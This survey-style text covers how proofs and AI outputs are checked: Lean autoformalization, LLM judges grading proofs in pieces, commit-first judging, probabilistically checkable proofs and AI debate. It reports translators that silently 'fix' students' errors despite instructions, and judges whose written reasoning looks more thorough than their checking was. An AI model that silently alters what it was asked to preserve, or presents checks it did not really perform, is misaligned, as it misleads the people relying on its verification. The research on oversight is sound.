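Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, built a system for students in an undergraduate linear algebra course. A student writes a proof in ordinary language. The system translates each step into Lean, tries to prove it, and shows the student an English version of the step that it checked. Experts reviewed the steps from 23 study sessions:

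| Student's step | Steps | Unfaithful translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (19%) |

The translation was therefore about eleven times as likely to be unfaithful when the student had made a mistake, which is when the check matters most. In 12 cases the system silently corrected a small error, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

A typical error was leaving out a transpose, the operation that swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. If *A* has three rows and two columns, the product *A*ᵀ*A* exists but *AA* does not, because the sizes don't match. Lean's ordinary matrix product doesn't allow *AA*, so a student's *AA* won't compile. The translator kept revising its code until it compiled, and so put the transpose back.

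Showing students the English version helped. They caught 83% of the unfaithful translations, and in 11 rounds of revision they found their own mistake by noticing that the system's version was different. When they missed an unfaithful translation, the system had usually marked the step green for correct, and they were focusing on the steps with error messages.

Silent correction is far more common in systems that translate and prove at the same time. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed one number or symbol in otherwise correct proofs and had seven models translate them. Among the translations that a judge could match to one version or the other, five models kept the change only 6% of the time on average. The other two, ProofFlow and ProofBridge, were built for translating proofs and kept it 26% and 42% of the time. In one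 proof, the researchers changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", and ProofBridge still wrote 4 = 2².

The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which encouraged the models to repair the proof. LeanSide writes down each step's claim before trying to prove it, which probably explains much of its lower rate. A system that restores the original proof so often is of little use for finding errors, however reliable the kernel is.

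### Ways to check the meaning

Mohammad and Sheikh compared several checks on Lean statements that they had seeded with errors using fixed rules, such as dropping a condition. The table shows each check's recall at a false positive rate of 2% to 3%.

| Check | Recall |
|---|---|
| Does the statement compile? | 11.4% |
| Can Lean's automatic tools prove it? | 41.2% |
| Does it match the original after translation back into English? | 58.9% |
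| Does an LLM judge consider it faithful? | 63.3% |
| Does it have the consequences it should? | 89.6% |

In **back-translation**, a model turns the Lean statement back into English, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. People who can't read Lean can take part, as LeanSide's students did. But back-translation can hide an error that depends on a definition. The faulty matrix statement would probably come back as "closed under products and inverses", which is what the exercise says.

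If a trusted formal version already exists, Lean can try to prove that the two versions are equivalent, meaning that each implies the other. Such a proof isn't enough on its own, because any two proved theorems imply each other. For example, the swapped version "implies" the extreme value theorem because we can prove that theorem from scratch without using the swapped version. So Zhang and colleagues accept a proof of equivalence only if each direction uses the statement it starts from.

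Failing to find a proof also leaves the question open. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove the equivalence of 183 pairs of translations that had met their criterion, each pair representing the same textbook statement. The search succeeded for only 113 pairs. When the two translations were written differently, it succeeded about half the time.

**Testing consequences.** Mohammad and Sheikh's own method doesn't need a trusted formal version. An LLM proposes statements that should follow from the theorem or imply it, and Lean's automatic tools test whether they do. For example, the extreme value theorem quickly implies that a continuous function on a compact set has an upper bound, but the swapped version doesn't help prove this.

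The paper's definition of faithfulness requires only that each statement be provable from the other, so it has the same weakness as a plain equivalence proof and counts the swapped version as faithful. In practice, a 30-second limit per test makes it harder for the tools to prove a theorem from scratch.

The 89.6% may also overstate how well the method works, because it looks for the same kinds of error that the researchers seeded. On 384 statements written by an LLM, the method still agreed with experts clearly more than the LLM judge did (a kappa of 0.77 versus 0.58).

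Newer LLM judges can be much better than the one in the table if they have the right evidence. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 460 formal statements, together with the relevant parts of the source text and the Lean definitions. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful statements.

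Astra was far less reliable at detecting missing evidence. In 85 cases, Feng and colleagues withheld text that determined the right verdict. Astra correctly declined to give a verdict in only 28% of these cases and gave a definite answer in the rest. One example is an exercise from a linear algebra textbook that explains on an earlier page that it covers both real and complex numbers. The Lean version covered only complex numbers, and a judge that reads the exercise alone can't tell that this is too narrow.

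Astra also found every defect in only 34% of the unfaithful statements, so someone who fixed only the errors it reported would often leave another behind.

Experts accepted the complex-only version into a well-known test set, and other experts later corrected it. In *Beyond Compilation*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of a random sample of translations. Across the reviews, a majority of reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean later confirmed were unfaithful.

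*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives a clearer measure of what careful readers miss. After people had written and reviewed Lean versions of 50 published theorems, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found errors in 11 of them. For another 7, the error was in the original paper, which had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false.

Rechecks of other test sets also found statements that people had accepted too readily. *SemantEq* (2026) reports that reviewers relabelled 102 pairs of statements from equivalent to non-equivalent, and *Fyan* (2026) reports that the labels of 56 out of 300 statements changed from consistent to inconsistent. Both rechecks used different criteria from the original labelling, so not all of these changes reflect human mistakes.

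*M2F* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing textbooks and papers, relies on human reading alone to approve statements, because a reviewing model can share the translating model's mistakes. The results from the *Annals* suggest that it is better to use both human and model reviewers. People also need to read the definitions behind a statement, such as the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups.

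### A verified program with two bugs

Programmers can use Lean to prove that software works, and such a proof covers only what its theorems state. In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the July kernel fault, described a test of one such program in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The program, lean-zip, compresses files. Ten AI agents had written it and proved theorems about it, including this one:

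decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*, for any data *d* smaller than 1 gigabyte.

Compressing data and then decompressing it therefore returns the original. The theorem does not require the compressed version to be smaller, so a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. It also does not cover files that lean-zip didn't create, such as one an attacker designed to cause a crash.

Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that the code would not look verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

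One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, and no theorems covered that code. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. Lean-zip used this figure without checking it, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes of data, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory. It calculates the sum with 64-bit numbers, which go back to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and may then write far more data than fits.

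The developers could have prevented the archive bug by proving a theorem about that part of the program. A theorem about lean-zip's code would not have exposed the runtime bug, because such proofs assume that the runtime works correctly. The agent found the runtime bug by running the compiled program, which includes the runtime.

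## Do language-model judges catch more when they grade smaller pieces?

Weaker judges usually catch more errors when they grade smaller pieces. In a test of a stronger judge, a method that split proofs into small pieces located errors better and flagged fewer correct proofs, but it didn't catch more of the incorrect ones. Splitting can also hide errors, because some mistakes don't lie in any single piece.

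### From final answers to single steps

Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes. The result, 1/4, is right, so a checker that looks only at the answer will miss the mistake, but one that judges each step can catch it.

Researchers who train models to do mathematics use both outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer, and process supervision, which also grades the steps that lead to it. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on school word problems for outcome supervision and *Let's Verify Step by Step*, from 2023, for process supervision. Process supervision needs many labelled steps, and Fang and colleagues add that a grader trained this way may need retraining as models improve. Many newer methods avoid this labelling and retraining by prompting an existing LLM to judge the pieces.

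### How often judges find the first wrong step

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, gave six models 550 proofs written by GPT-4o. Mathematics PhD students had marked each proof as correct or identified its first wrong step. Each model read the whole proof and replied with either "correct" or a step number. The table shows the percentage of proofs for which each model gave exactly the right reply, and the percentage for which it at least recognized whether the proof was correct.

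| Judge | Olympiad: exact reply | Olympiad: right or wrong | University: exact reply | University: right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 82.9 | 70.0 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.7 | 89.1 | 64.5 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 48.0 | 71.1 | 72.0 | 82.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.7 | 76.0 | 61.0 | 76.5 |

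The university figures are less impressive given that 130 of those 200 proofs are correct. A program that always replied "correct" would score 65% on both measures, and Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B score below that for exact replies.

The judges also did little reasoning. GPT-5.4 used about 900 tokens (word fragments) per proof on average, including the problem and the proof itself. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, or the same models with long reasoning, might do much better. However, the mistakes in GPT-4o's proofs may be easier to spot than those in newer models' proofs.

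### Checking a solution block by block

Fang and colleagues' method, Graph of Verification, judges a solution in pieces:

1. Represent the solution as a graph, with an arrow from each statement to every statement that relies on it. The arrows must not form a loop, since that would be circular reasoning.
2. Put the statements in an order where each one comes after everything it relies on.
3. Ask an LLM to judge each statement in turn, giving it earlier statements that have already passed.
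4. Stop at the first statement that fails.

A judge can give one verdict to a block of neighbouring statements, such as a paragraph. If the block is the whole solution, this is the same as the ordinary method of judging it all at once.

The first test used addition pyramids. Each starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and every new row holds the sums of neighbouring pairs from the row before, until one number is left. A pyramid with eight starting numbers takes 28 additions. The researchers changed one digit in about half of the pyramids.

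Fang and colleagues scored the judge out of 100 by combining how often it passed a correct pyramid with how often it located the first error in a faulty one. With eight starting numbers, Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it judged the whole pyramid and 98.1 when it judged one addition at a time. With two starting numbers, which require only one addition, the two methods scored about the same.

The prompt for the whole pyramid had told the model to examine every equation, and the model's written reasoning appeared to do so. Like GPT-5's explanations of wrong page citations, this reasoning made the checking look more careful than it was. A calculator would check the equations perfectly.

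The second test used ProcessBench, a set of written solutions in which people had marked the first wrong paragraph. Each paragraph was a block, and the judge also received all the earlier paragraphs. The table gives results for the hardest problems, in percent. "Correct flagged" is the false positive rate.

| Judge | First error located: whole solution | First error located: by paragraph | Correct flagged: whole solution | Correct flagged: by paragraph |
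|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.4 | 30.1 | 54.0 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.9 | 42.3 | 23.6 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.4 | 55.0 | 10.0 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.7 | 49.4 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.9 | 57.0 | 10.0 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47.3 | 57.6 | 28.9 | 32.8 |

All six judges located more errors, but four also flagged more correct solutions. Llama's false alarms rose almost as much as its successes. Merely flagging more paragraphs would rarely identify the one with the error, so part of Llama's gain is probably real.

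Some extra false alarms are to be expected, because a solution now fails if any one of its paragraphs fails. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of correct paragraphs, independently of each other, then the chance of flagging a correct solution with *n* paragraphs is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 2% and 20 paragraphs, this comes to about 33%.

A missed error can also mislead the judge later, because the prompt presents the earlier paragraphs under the heading "Correct Preceding Steps". If the judge misses the first error, the next prompt labels the faulty paragraph as correct.

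Fang and colleagues also compared their results with PARC's, a method that first asks an LLM to pick out the premises each step needs. On problems from the MATH test set, Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.7 with all the earlier paragraphs and 66.5 with PARC. This suggests that irrelevant text does less harm than badly chosen premises, although the two methods may differ in other ways.

### Turning steps into claims that Lean can test

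Wang and colleagues' own method, FaithSieve, uses smaller pieces than paragraphs and looks for formal evidence about the suspicious ones.

1. An LLM splits each step of the proof into smaller moves, with instructions to keep any mistakes.
2. It records what the proof has established before and after each move, and what remains to be proved. For example, a proof might split into one branch where *m* is odd and another where *m* is even.
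3. It rates how suspicious each move is and selects the earliest suspicious one, along with up to six moves before it.
4. It writes down what must be true for each selected move to be valid. For a split into cases, this may be that the cases cover every possibility.
5. A program tests purely numerical claims. For the rest, an LLM writes a Lean statement, and another check scores whether it means the same as the original claim.
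6. If the statement passes, an LLM tries to prove it in Lean, or to prove the opposite if the move looks wrong. Failing to find a proof within ten minutes counts as inconclusive.
7. The system combines the results and reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it.

In one proof, a step derived *a* = 4/3 from the equations 12*a* − 2*b* = 20 and 9*a* + *b* = 14. The system proved in Lean that *a* cannot be 4/3. The paper then adds twice the second equation to the first and gives 30*a* = 24 as the result, so *a* is 4/5. The right-hand side should be 20 + 28 = 48, which makes *a* 8/5. This explanation is also a near-miss error, and the Lean proof doesn't expose it because it establishes only that *a* is not 4/3.

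The next table compares FaithSieve with a single verdict on the whole proof, using GPT-5.4 for both.

| | Olympiad: whole proof | Olympiad: FaithSieve | University: whole proof | University: FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proofs flagged | 189 of 197 | 189 of 197 | 66 of 70 | 64 of 70 |
| First wrong step located | 133 of 197 | 146 of 197 | 42 of 70 | 48 of 70 |
| Correct proofs flagged | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |

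FaithSieve more than halved the false alarms and located more of the errors, which makes its flags much more useful to someone repairing a proof. But its recall on wrong proofs was no higher than the single verdict's. GPT-5.4 already flagged about 95% of those proofs, so there was little room for improvement.

FaithSieve used 137 times as many tokens as a single verdict, but repeated judging doesn't explain the gain. On the university proofs, taking the majority of five verdicts from GPT-5.4 raised the share of exact replies by only one percentage point, compared with 9.5 points for FaithSieve. In another test, Qwen3.5-9B gave 241 verdicts on each problem, using about as many tokens as FaithSieve. Its exact accuracy was 51%, compared with FaithSieve's 61%. On 90 of the 200 problems, all 241 verdicts were the same, so voting could not change the result. These verdicts were short, and the experiment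 did not test whether a model could do better by using the same number of tokens to reason at length.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The figures are percentages of exact replies on the Olympiad proofs.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole proof | 72.3 | 53.7 |
| Small pieces, judged without Lean or other programs | 73.4 | 71.1 |
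| Full system without the check on meaning | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Full system | 81.4 | 74.0 |

Splitting the proof gave the small model most of its gain. For GPT-5.4, splitting added about one point, and the larger gain came only with formal evidence. That evidence had to pass the check on meaning, because without the check GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than with no splitting.

The check on meaning is also the weakest part of the system. In a sample of 135 Lean statements, experts judged 20 unfaithful, and the check had accepted 13 of those. The splitting can go wrong too. Experts reviewed 50 proofs and found that the split version had preserved the first error in 43.

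### Finer scores for whole answers

Kwok and colleagues' LLM-as-a-Verifier keeps the whole answer as its unit and makes the score finer instead. It compares attempts at the same task, such as two runs of a coding agent:

1. An LLM reads the task and both attempts and scores each attempt on a scale with 20 levels.
2. The method takes an average of the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, instead of using only the most likely level.
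3. It repeats the judgment several times and averages the results.
4. It does this separately for three criteria: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. It then averages the three.

Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of deserving 4 points and a 40% chance of deserving 5, and gives the other a 55% chance of 4 and a 45% chance of 5. An ordinary judge would score both attempts 4. Step 2 uses their average scores, 4.40 and 4.45, so the second attempt wins.

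The researchers tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on attempts from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scores higher than the failed one.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scale refined from 1 level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Judgments repeated 16 times instead of once | 74.7% | about 77.5% |
| Three criteria combined, compared with the best one alone | 76.4% | 78.3% |

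These gains overlap, so they can't be added together. Much of the gain from the finer scale probably comes from breaking ties, which don't count as successes. The paper also measures the gap between the scores of successful and failed attempts, relative to how much that gap varies. This ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps followed a bell curve, that increase would add less than one percentage point to the accuracy.

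One task shows what happens when ties disappear. Two agents had to speed up a database query without changing its results. One compared the old and new results on the real database, and the other never did. Kwok and colleagues had the judge compare the two attempts 100 times with each scoring method:

| Scoring | Right attempt ahead | Tie | Wrong attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score out of 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
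| Weighted average on the same scale | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average with 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If a coin toss settled each tie, the first method would choose correctly about 56 times, so the finer scores contain useful information. But they also turn 23 ties into wrong verdicts. The judge had found the missing comparison in its reasoning but treated it as a minor difference, a misjudgment that a finer scale can't correct.

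Finer scores are still useful for choosing among several attempts. When GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the method raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. Deciding whether to pass a single piece of work is a different problem.

### Is it best to check every step?

Not always, when the aim is to steer a model towards a right answer. In a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Chen and colleagues varied how often a verifier scored answers while a model was still writing them. The system repeats three steps:

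1. Score the partial answers and keep the best few.
2. Extend each of these by *g* − 1 steps without calling the verifier.
3. Write *B* alternative versions of the next step for each one, then score again.

With *g* = 1, the verifier scores every step. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best interval depended on the model that wrote the answers:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest writer, did best with a check every third step. Its peak accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher than with a check at every step.
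- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did best with a check every second step, and worse with one every fourth.
- Llama 3.2 3B, which had no special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step.

Stronger models can write several correct steps in a row, so they need less supervision. Chen and colleagues add that the usual "step" is just text between blank lines, and that a verdict given mid-thought may be unreliable. In more than half of cases, the verifier's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps.

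In MATH-500, harder problems needed more frequent checks. But on AIME, a set of even harder problems, less frequent checks tended to work better for all three models. The researchers suggest that the verifier may be less reliable on such problems, or that a wider search may help more.

The savings came mostly from writing less text. For each answer it keeps, the system writes (*g* − 1 + *B*)/*g* steps for every step the answer advances. With four alternatives (*B* = 4), that is 4 steps when *g* = 1 and 2 when *g* = 3. When the researchers set the interval by each problem's difficulty, accuracy reached 90.1%, compared with 87.0% for a standard search that checked every step and used about twice the computing. The best alternative, another search that checked every step, reached 89.2%.

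This experiment measured the accuracy of final answers, not how many errors the verifier detected. An error in one partial answer does no harm if the system then chooses another, but someone checking a finished report has only that report. The verifier also scores everything written so far, so it still reads the steps in between when it checks every third step, whereas checking a random sample would leave the other steps unread.

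### Errors that splitting hides

Fact-checkers use the same idea when they split a long claim into shorter ones. *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supports earlier researchers' calls for this approach with an example passage about the International Olympic Committee. The passage gives the right founding date and headquarters but wrongly says that the committee organises the Paralympics. A single verdict on the passage was "true", while separate verdicts identified the false part. Under the paper's rule, the whole claim is false if any part is false.

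However, the parts together have to mean the same as the whole. For example, a program might split the invented sentence "In patients under 65, the drug cut hospital admissions by 12%" into "The trial included patients under 65" and "The drug cut hospital admissions by 12%". The second part omits the age limit, so a checker could reject it even if the original sentence is true. If the original had given the wrong age group, a checker could pass both parts and miss the error.

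Mitra and colleagues give examples of other ways in which splitting can change a claim:

| Original claim | Faulty part | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney, the capital of Australia, is known for its Opera House | Sydney is the capital of New South Wales | The program corrected the error |
| Sales will reach 30 million if growth stays the same | Growth stays the same | A condition became a fact |
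| Amanda Bauer attended the University of Cincinnati, whose nickname is Bearcats | Amanda Bauer attended the University of Cincinnati | The nickname is missing, so nobody checks it |

The first of these is the same kind of silent correction that occurs when models translate faulty proofs into Lean.

In this study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 split 733 complex claims, and both scored close to the ideal for keeping context and inventing nothing. But those scores came from an automatic evaluator that measured both qualities poorly. On a separate set, its LLM-based scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.14 for context and 0.34 for invented content.

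Even a faithful split can hide a conflict between two parts. Suppose one step of a proof takes a whole number *n* and chooses a positive *x* smaller than 1/*n*, and a later step chooses *n* to be larger than 1/*x*. Each choice is possible on its own, but the first requires *nx* < 1 and the second *nx* > 1. A judge that receives only one step at a time has no basis for rejecting either, but if it also received the earlier steps, it could detect that the proof had already fixed *n*.

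An omission is harder still, because there is no faulty piece to judge. Take the equation *x*² = 2*x*. If a solution gives only *x* = 2, substituting 2 into the equation confirms it, but the solution has missed *x* = 0. *Grading the Graders* describes this as the difference between correctness and completeness. If *C* is the set of proposed answers and *P*(*x*) means that *x* solves the problem, then

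- correctness means that *P*(*x*) is true for every *x* in *C*
- completeness means that every *x* for which *P*(*x*) is true is in *C*.

Checking the proposed answers one by one can show only that each is correct. To show that none are missing, a checker needs another way to find all the answers, such as an algebra program that solves the equation.

The paper, from August 2026, also tested a system that split mathematics problems into subproblems, solved and verified each one, and combined the results. The system's verifier had passed all 42 of its unit tests, which are small tests of a single component. On 20 problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the same LLM working alone solved all 20 every time.

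The verifier could check only the subproblems the LLM gave it, and these were sometimes the wrong ones. The LLM could also change a result when it combined the pieces. In one case, it gave the combined range as −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Checks on the individual steps could not catch that error, but a check on the final answer did.

Since the LLM alone got everything right, the experiment could reveal harm from splitting but not a benefit. It used one model family, and the author also wrote the unit tests. Even so, it shows why a perfect score on single components is weak evidence about the system that chooses what they check.

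### Cheap checks on single equations

Some pieces don't need an LLM judge. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) uses an ordinary program to check equations while a model is still writing its solution. The program substitutes sample values for the variables in each completed equation and compares the two sides. If they differ, it deletes whatever the model has written after that line and adds a short note that the line is wrong. The model then tries to correct the line.

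Each check takes about 25 thousandths of a second on an ordinary processor. The researchers tested three models on 2,700 problems, five times each:

| Model | Right answers without checks | Right answers with checks | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 7% |

Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points among answers with a flagged equation and did not measurably change among the others. This suggests that the checks themselves produced the gain.

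Depending on the model, the program found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, so it missed many errors. It also flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 38% of that model's answers were wrong without the checks. Some of the flagged answers must therefore have been ones that would have come out right anyway, either because the model would have corrected itself or because the flag was a false alarm.

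The program can raise false alarms because it checks each equation without its context. For example, √(*x*²) = *x* is true in a problem where *x* is positive, but the program may try a negative value and reject the equation.

The same lack of context lets errors through. Suppose a solution finds the area of a triangle with base 6 and height 4 by writing 6 × 4 = 24. The equation is right, but the solution used the formula for a rectangle, and the triangle's area is 12. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't show that a solution addresses the right problem, uses a sound strategy or starts from valid premises.

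### Judges that solve the problem first

A judge can catch a missing root or a wrong formula by comparing the work with an independent solution. In commit-first judging, an LLM solves the problem before it sees the proposed answer, then accepts that answer only if it matches its own. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, cites an earlier study by Zhou that tested this method. A judge that worked through the problem step by step accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it could see the proposed answer as it worked, and 1.2% when it solved the problem first.

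Gozel tested the method on short Python programs. In each run, a search produced 96 programs, repeatedly keeping those that scored best on a combination of visible tests and a verdict from Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed which programs were correct. The table shows how many programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
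|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Read durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

The faulty interval programs merged ranges that don't touch, such as 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. The ordinary judge found the line that caused this and described what the line did, but gave the programs full marks because it misread the task as requiring these merges. Grading smaller pieces would not have helped, since the judge had already examined the right line.

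Commit-first judging solved that problem because the judge's own interval program was correct. On the duration task, the judge's program wrongly accepted some badly formed text, so the comparison favoured programs with the same fault. In one run, the final programs were exactly as accurate on the hidden tests as the judge's own solution. Two other tasks showed no such errors under either method, so the evidence for each effect comes from only one task.

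The success on intervals may also have involved some luck. When Gozel asked Opus 4.8 to solve that task three more times, it succeeded only once. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, succeeded all three times, and as an ordinary judge it gave high scores to only 4 faulty interval programs out of 96. Neither model solved the duration task in three attempts. Asking a judge to solve a few of the tasks first, and marking its answers with tests it hasn't seen, therefore gives some warning of where its verdicts may be wrong. Here, this cost about 3 pence for Haiku and 15 pence for Opus.

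## Can a checker read only part of an argument and still catch one error?

A checker can catch a single error without reading the whole argument, but reading parts at random rarely works. The checker needs either an argument written in a form that spreads the error over many places or an opponent who points to the faulty step.

### Checking steps at random

Suppose an argument has *n* steps and exactly one is wrong. If a checker examines *k* different steps at random, its chance of examining the wrong one is *k*/*n*. If it examines 10 of 200 steps, the chance is 5%. To reach 95%, it would have to examine 190.

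Widespread errors are much easier to find. If a fraction *f* of the steps is wrong, the chance that at least one of *k* random checks lands on an error is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Steps checked | One wrong step in 200 | One step in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 65% |
| 29 | 14.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 50% | over 99.9% |

When one step in ten is wrong, the length of the argument hardly matters, and 29 random checks would be enough even for an argument of two million steps. Random checks are therefore better at showing that work is generally poor, or at estimating error rates across many outputs, than at finding one near-miss error.

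Both formulas hold only if the checker recognises every wrong step it reads. A checker that detects only 60% of them would find the single error 3% of the time instead of 5%.

### Spreading one error through a proof

In the early 1990s, computer scientists found how to rewrite mathematical proofs so that random checks can catch errors. Researchers credit this result, the probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) theorem, jointly to a paper by Arora and Safra and to *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, by Arora, Lund and colleagues.

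The survey article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* explains the difficulty researchers had to overcome. A program can turn a formal claim and a limit on the length of its proof into a long list of conditions on true-or-false values, each involving only three values. A proof within that limit corresponds to a choice of values that meets every condition. If no such proof exists, every choice breaks at least one condition, but some choices break only one. For those choices, a checker that tests a single condition at random finds the fault about once in *n* attempts, where *n* is the number of conditions.

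The solution is to make the author store the values with a great deal of redundancy. Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, compares this to error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a noisy transmission. One such code takes a message of bits, such as *a*, *b* and *c*, and records whether the sum of each possible selection is odd (1) or even (0):

| Message | None | *a* | *b* | *c* | *a*+*b* | *a*+*c* | *b*+*c* | *a*+*b*+*c* |
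|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two messages differ in one bit out of three, but their encodings differ in four entries out of eight. With this code, the encodings of any two different messages differ in half of their entries, however long the messages are.

A dishonest author could submit entries that don't encode any message. To test for this, the checker picks two selections at random, such as *a*+*b* and *b*+*c*. Adding them gives *a*+*c*, because *b* appears twice and cancels out. The checker reads the entries for all three selections and checks whether the first two add up to the third, counting 1 + 1 as 0 because two odd numbers add up to an even one. If the submission differs from every valid encoding in at least a fraction *δ* of its entries, it fails this test with probability at least *δ*/2.

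Other random tests check whether the encoded values meet the conditions. The simple code above doubles in length with each extra bit, so the full construction also uses more compact codes built from polynomials.

The PCP theorem guarantees the following:

- If the claim is true, there is a proof that the checker always accepts.
- If the claim is false, the checker rejects any supposed proof at least half the time.
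- The number of bits the checker reads is fixed, however long the proof is.

Repeating the check *m* times with fresh random choices reduces the chance of accepting a false claim to at most (1/2)ᵐ, which is less than one in a thousand for *m* = 10. In Harsha and Sudan's *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, each round reads 16 bits and rejects a false claim with probability close to one half, so ten rounds would read only 160 bits.

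### Why this doesn't work directly on prose or code

The author has to write a much longer proof so that the checker can read only a small part of it. In Harsha and Sudan's version, the new proof's length grows slightly faster than the cube of the original's, so a proof of a thousand bits could become one of more than a billion. The length grows far more slowly in later constructions, but their checkers have to read more bits.

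The method also requires a formal claim and a formal proof. "This report is well supported" is not a formal claim, and reading 160 random bits of an ordinary report would reveal almost nothing about whether the report is well supported. A programmer could write a formal specification of what a program should do, but the specification might be wrong, like the unfaithful translations into Lean.

Formal proofs in Lean meet this requirement, but the method is less necessary for them because a kernel can check the whole proof. Several kernels did this for the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

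Human judgement creates a deeper problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that can consult a "black box", meaning something that answers questions without revealing how it works. A person judging whether a contract clause is fair is one example. The conditions in a PCP have to describe every step completely, and nobody can completely describe how a person judges.

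Even for formal proofs, the theorem's guarantee covers only false claims, so a checker may accept a faulty proof of a true claim, such as the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

### Letting an opponent choose the step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed another way to check an argument while reading only part of it. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge who could not solve the problem alone decides which wins. Each system has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's argument, so the judge can concentrate on what they dispute. In the heart-drug example, an opponent could point out that the 12% in Table 3 is in the row for hospital admissions, and the judge would only have to read that row's label.

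Debate can find an error among a huge number of steps. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The correct numbers are 95 below 500 and 73 above, so to reach 169 she has to lie about at least one half. She might claim 95 and 74.
2. Bob names the half with the wrong count.
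3. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob again names a part with a wrong count.
4. After about ten rounds, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The judge does a few additions and one test for primality. For a million numbers, the debate would take about 20 rounds.

Alice can also write out all her work at the start. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge then has to read. They represent the work as a network of *s* logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads

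log₂(*s*) + 3 bits,

where log₂(*s*) bits identify the gate and the other three are its output and two inputs. For about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits. Checking one gate at random would find a single faulty gate about once in a million attempts.

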